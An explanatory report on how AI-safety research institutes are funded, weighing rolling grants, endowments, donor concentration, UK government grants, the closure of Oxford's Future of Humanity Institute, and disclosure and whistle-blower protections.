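An institute with a three-year grant has three years of guaranteed funding on the first day and almost none in the last few months. If the donor instead decides each year whether to extend the grant by another year, the institute always has at least two years' notice. The donor can spend the same amount each year, but gives up the freedom to leave quickly. If Good Ventures had made grants this way, the researchers it dropped in 2024 would have had until 2026 to find other funders.

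Reserves also give an institute more time if donations stop. An institute that spends $2 million a year needs $2 million in the bank to survive a year without donations. Building that up means hiring fewer people, and donors may think a group with a large balance doesn't need their help.

An endowment removes the need for renewal altogether. The institute invests the gift and spends a small share each year, often about 4%, so that the fund can last indefinitely. To pay out $2 million a year it needs $2 million / 0.04 = $50 million. Recent grants in AI safety are large enough to make this imaginable:

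| Grant | Amount | What 4% would pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI, September 2025 | $28.7M | $1.1M |
| Redwood Research, November 2025 | $36.6M | $1.5M |
| Resolution, July 2026, without the conditional part | $108M | $4.3M |

However, the donors meant the institutes to spend this money much faster. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, FAR AI's grant provides about $9.6 million a year for three years. As an endowment, it would pay for roughly an eighth as much work each year. Coefficient's $400 million of AI-safety grants in 2025 could have endowed eight institutes at $2 million a year each, but that would have left nothing for anyone else.

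Endowments are even less attractive to donors who think time is short. A $50 million endowment pays out $10 million in five years, so a donor who expects the most important decisions about AI within that time would leave four-fifths of the gift unspent when those decisions were made. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter of March 2026, Alexander Berger wrote that its leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon. A donor who takes that possibility seriously has a good reason to refuse an endowment, even if it wants its grantees to be independent.

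Researchers with an endowment might use their freedom to follow the evidence, or to keep studying a question that other researchers have abandoned for good reason.

### More donors behind the same staff

Coefficient was already attracting other donors before it opened all its funds to them in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) put their gifts at more than $100 million in 2024. In 2025 they gave at least $200 million, about a fifth of all the money Coefficient directed that year.

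The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) puts Coefficient's outside donations at more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health, so existential-risk research probably received little of this money. In October 2025 Coefficient was also advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety.

Extra donors make a fund less likely to run out of money, but they add little diversity of judgement if the same staff choose the grants. Coefficient Giving said on the Effective Altruism Forum that its field-building team had kept the same members, structure and work, although the team's grants would now come from two funds. It accepted that donors might divide their money between funds differently than its staff would. New donors can therefore shift money from AI to malaria, for example, but Coefficient's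 staff still decide which AI researchers get grants.

Suppose Moskovitz and Tuna supply 80% of a fund and 20 other donors supply 1% each. The effective number of funders is about 1.6 when measured by who provides the money, but only one when measured by who chooses the grants. Tuna says most of Coefficient's partners don't belong to effective altruism. They may therefore bring different views, but they came to Coefficient because they wanted its advice.

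Coefficient's experience illustrates why separate judgement matters. It admitted it had been slow to recognise that better AI systems were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and said it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some. Coefficient then raised its technical-safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A donor who gave through the smaller fund in 2024 might have avoided Coefficient's mistake.

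Few people can provide this second opinion. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient has 70 of the 109 staff who work on AI safety at the main grantmakers, and that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled many small donations, is closing. EA Funds is starting a replacement with about $1 million, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient was expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

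The new structure may also make Coefficient harder to scrutinise. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that each fund presents its own featured grants, instead of listing them in one central database, and names only the donors who agree to be named. Outsiders can still add up the published grants, but they can't always tell who funded them.

### Government money

Governments can keep a field going when philanthropists lose interest, and they don't need to share a donor's philosophy. Britain's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of all applications. Grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might control AI systems, so the programme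 reached well beyond the usual AI-safety non-profits.

Some of the money still comes from AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft also contributed. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) links the gifts to questions about Britain's digital sovereignty, its ability to control the technology it relies on. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so a grantee didn't have to please OpenAI directly. But the institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their plans for achieving results, which gave a government body some influence over the research before it began.

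Public money can be unreliable too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that applications for its next grant round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down a philanthropist's offer in order to wait for the second round could have been left without either grant.

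The institute also answers to ministers, because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its researchers are civil servants, who can't easily criticise government policy in public. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Part of the difficulty may be that the institute needs AI companies to let it test their best models, and they could refuse if it pressed for rules they disliked.

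Ministers promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is $161 million, almost exactly what Coefficient committed to Resolution. The money will strengthen the government's own testing, but an outside institute will benefit only if some of it goes to grants.

Government funding brings different pressures from a philanthropist's, which is the best argument for taking both. A change of minister is unlikely to coincide with a decision by Moskovitz and Tuna to stop giving, so an institute that gets half its budget from the government and half from them will rarely lose both halves at once.

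### When the host closes the institute

Universities can protect researchers from donors by paying their salaries, as they did for scholars of law and economics. Oxford hosted the Future of Humanity Institute, but the institute depended on outside grants, and Oxford restricted how it could use them.

The Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. Donors were still willing to pay. One researcher, Jan Kulveit, had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropist offered money to extend the forecasts worldwide. Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty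 decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

No cap or matching scheme would have helped, because the institute couldn't raise money from anyone. An endowment might not have helped either if the university had controlled how the institute spent it.

In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise research. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Former staff believed the faculty wanted to restrict their work, but they also described failings of their own. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university. The institute acknowledged in its final report, quoted by Cherwell, that it had put too little effort into university politics. In 2023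 Oxford also suspended Bostrom for several months while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. It concluded that he was not a racist, and told him the email had played no part in the closure. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public.

The staff considered moving to the physics faculty, joining an Oxford college or leaving the university, but they valued the Oxford name and stayed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, did become independent and continued after the institute closed. In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended $756,000 for the centre, most of it as a matching pledge. A non-profit outside a university has to run its own payroll, find its own lawyers and build its own reputation, and it depends more on its donors.

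A donor could reduce the danger by stating in the grant agreement that unspent money goes with the researchers if their host university stops them from using it. The university would have to agree to this, which is easier to arrange before a dispute begins.

### Disclosure, findings and complaints

Disclosure helps readers spot conflicts of interest. GiveWell, for example, discloses that Tuna sits on its board and that its own chief executive sits on Coefficient's. Disclosure has few drawbacks, other than losing donors who will give only anonymously. Evaluators such as METR go further and refuse some company-linked gifts.

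Donors can also let grantees decide how to use the money. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation, for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose, and he gave it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy left the choice of project to Matheny, but it had chosen him, and he had earlier founded a Georgetown University research centre with its money. Berger warned in his 2026 letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", though he also wanted his staff to take more responsibility for solving whole problems. A grant agreement that gives the donor no right to approve or delay publication would protect findings more directly than relying on the donor's good intentions.

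No large funder in the field appears to publish a full list of its refusals, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes fairly close. For each group it supports, it publishes the amount each panel of evaluators recommended, including zeros, so readers can see where the panels disagreed. For instance, the main panel recommended nothing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, while the Fairness panel recommended $318,000. The fund doesn't list applicants that every panel rejected.

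The changes at Effective Ventures after 2022 addressed a different danger, that the people who oversee a charity may be too close to its donor. The trustees who had also run the Future Fund are no longer on the board, and the charity now checks large donors' backgrounds. Once its projects have split off, one can't expose the others to a donor's bankruptcy, but each needs its own board and accounts, and a small one may struggle to afford a lawyer.

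Whistle-blowers have some legal protection, but it is poorly suited to this field. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers who report crimes, dangers to health or safety and certain other kinds of wrongdoing. An employee of Effective Ventures who reported fraud could have relied on it. It probably wouldn't protect a researcher who complains that a colleague softened a conclusion to please a funder, because softening a conclusion is usually legal. The act also mainly protects workers from their employers, and donors don't employ the staff of the institutes they fund.

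Some whistle-blower support depends on the same donors. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 for OAISIS, now called AIWI, which helps people inside AI companies raise concerns. To his credit, Tallinn was offering to pay for help that could embarrass Anthropic, in which he was an early investor. But an employee with a complaint about Tallinn's own giving would need to seek help elsewhere.

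Donors could make disagreement less frightening by promising a final year of funding to any grantee they decide not to renew. The promise would apply whatever the donor's reason, so a grantee would not have to prove that it was being punished for criticism. For an institute that gets $1 million a year from the donor, the promise would cost at most $1 million, and the director would know before publishing anything how long the staff would keep their jobs if the donor withdrew.
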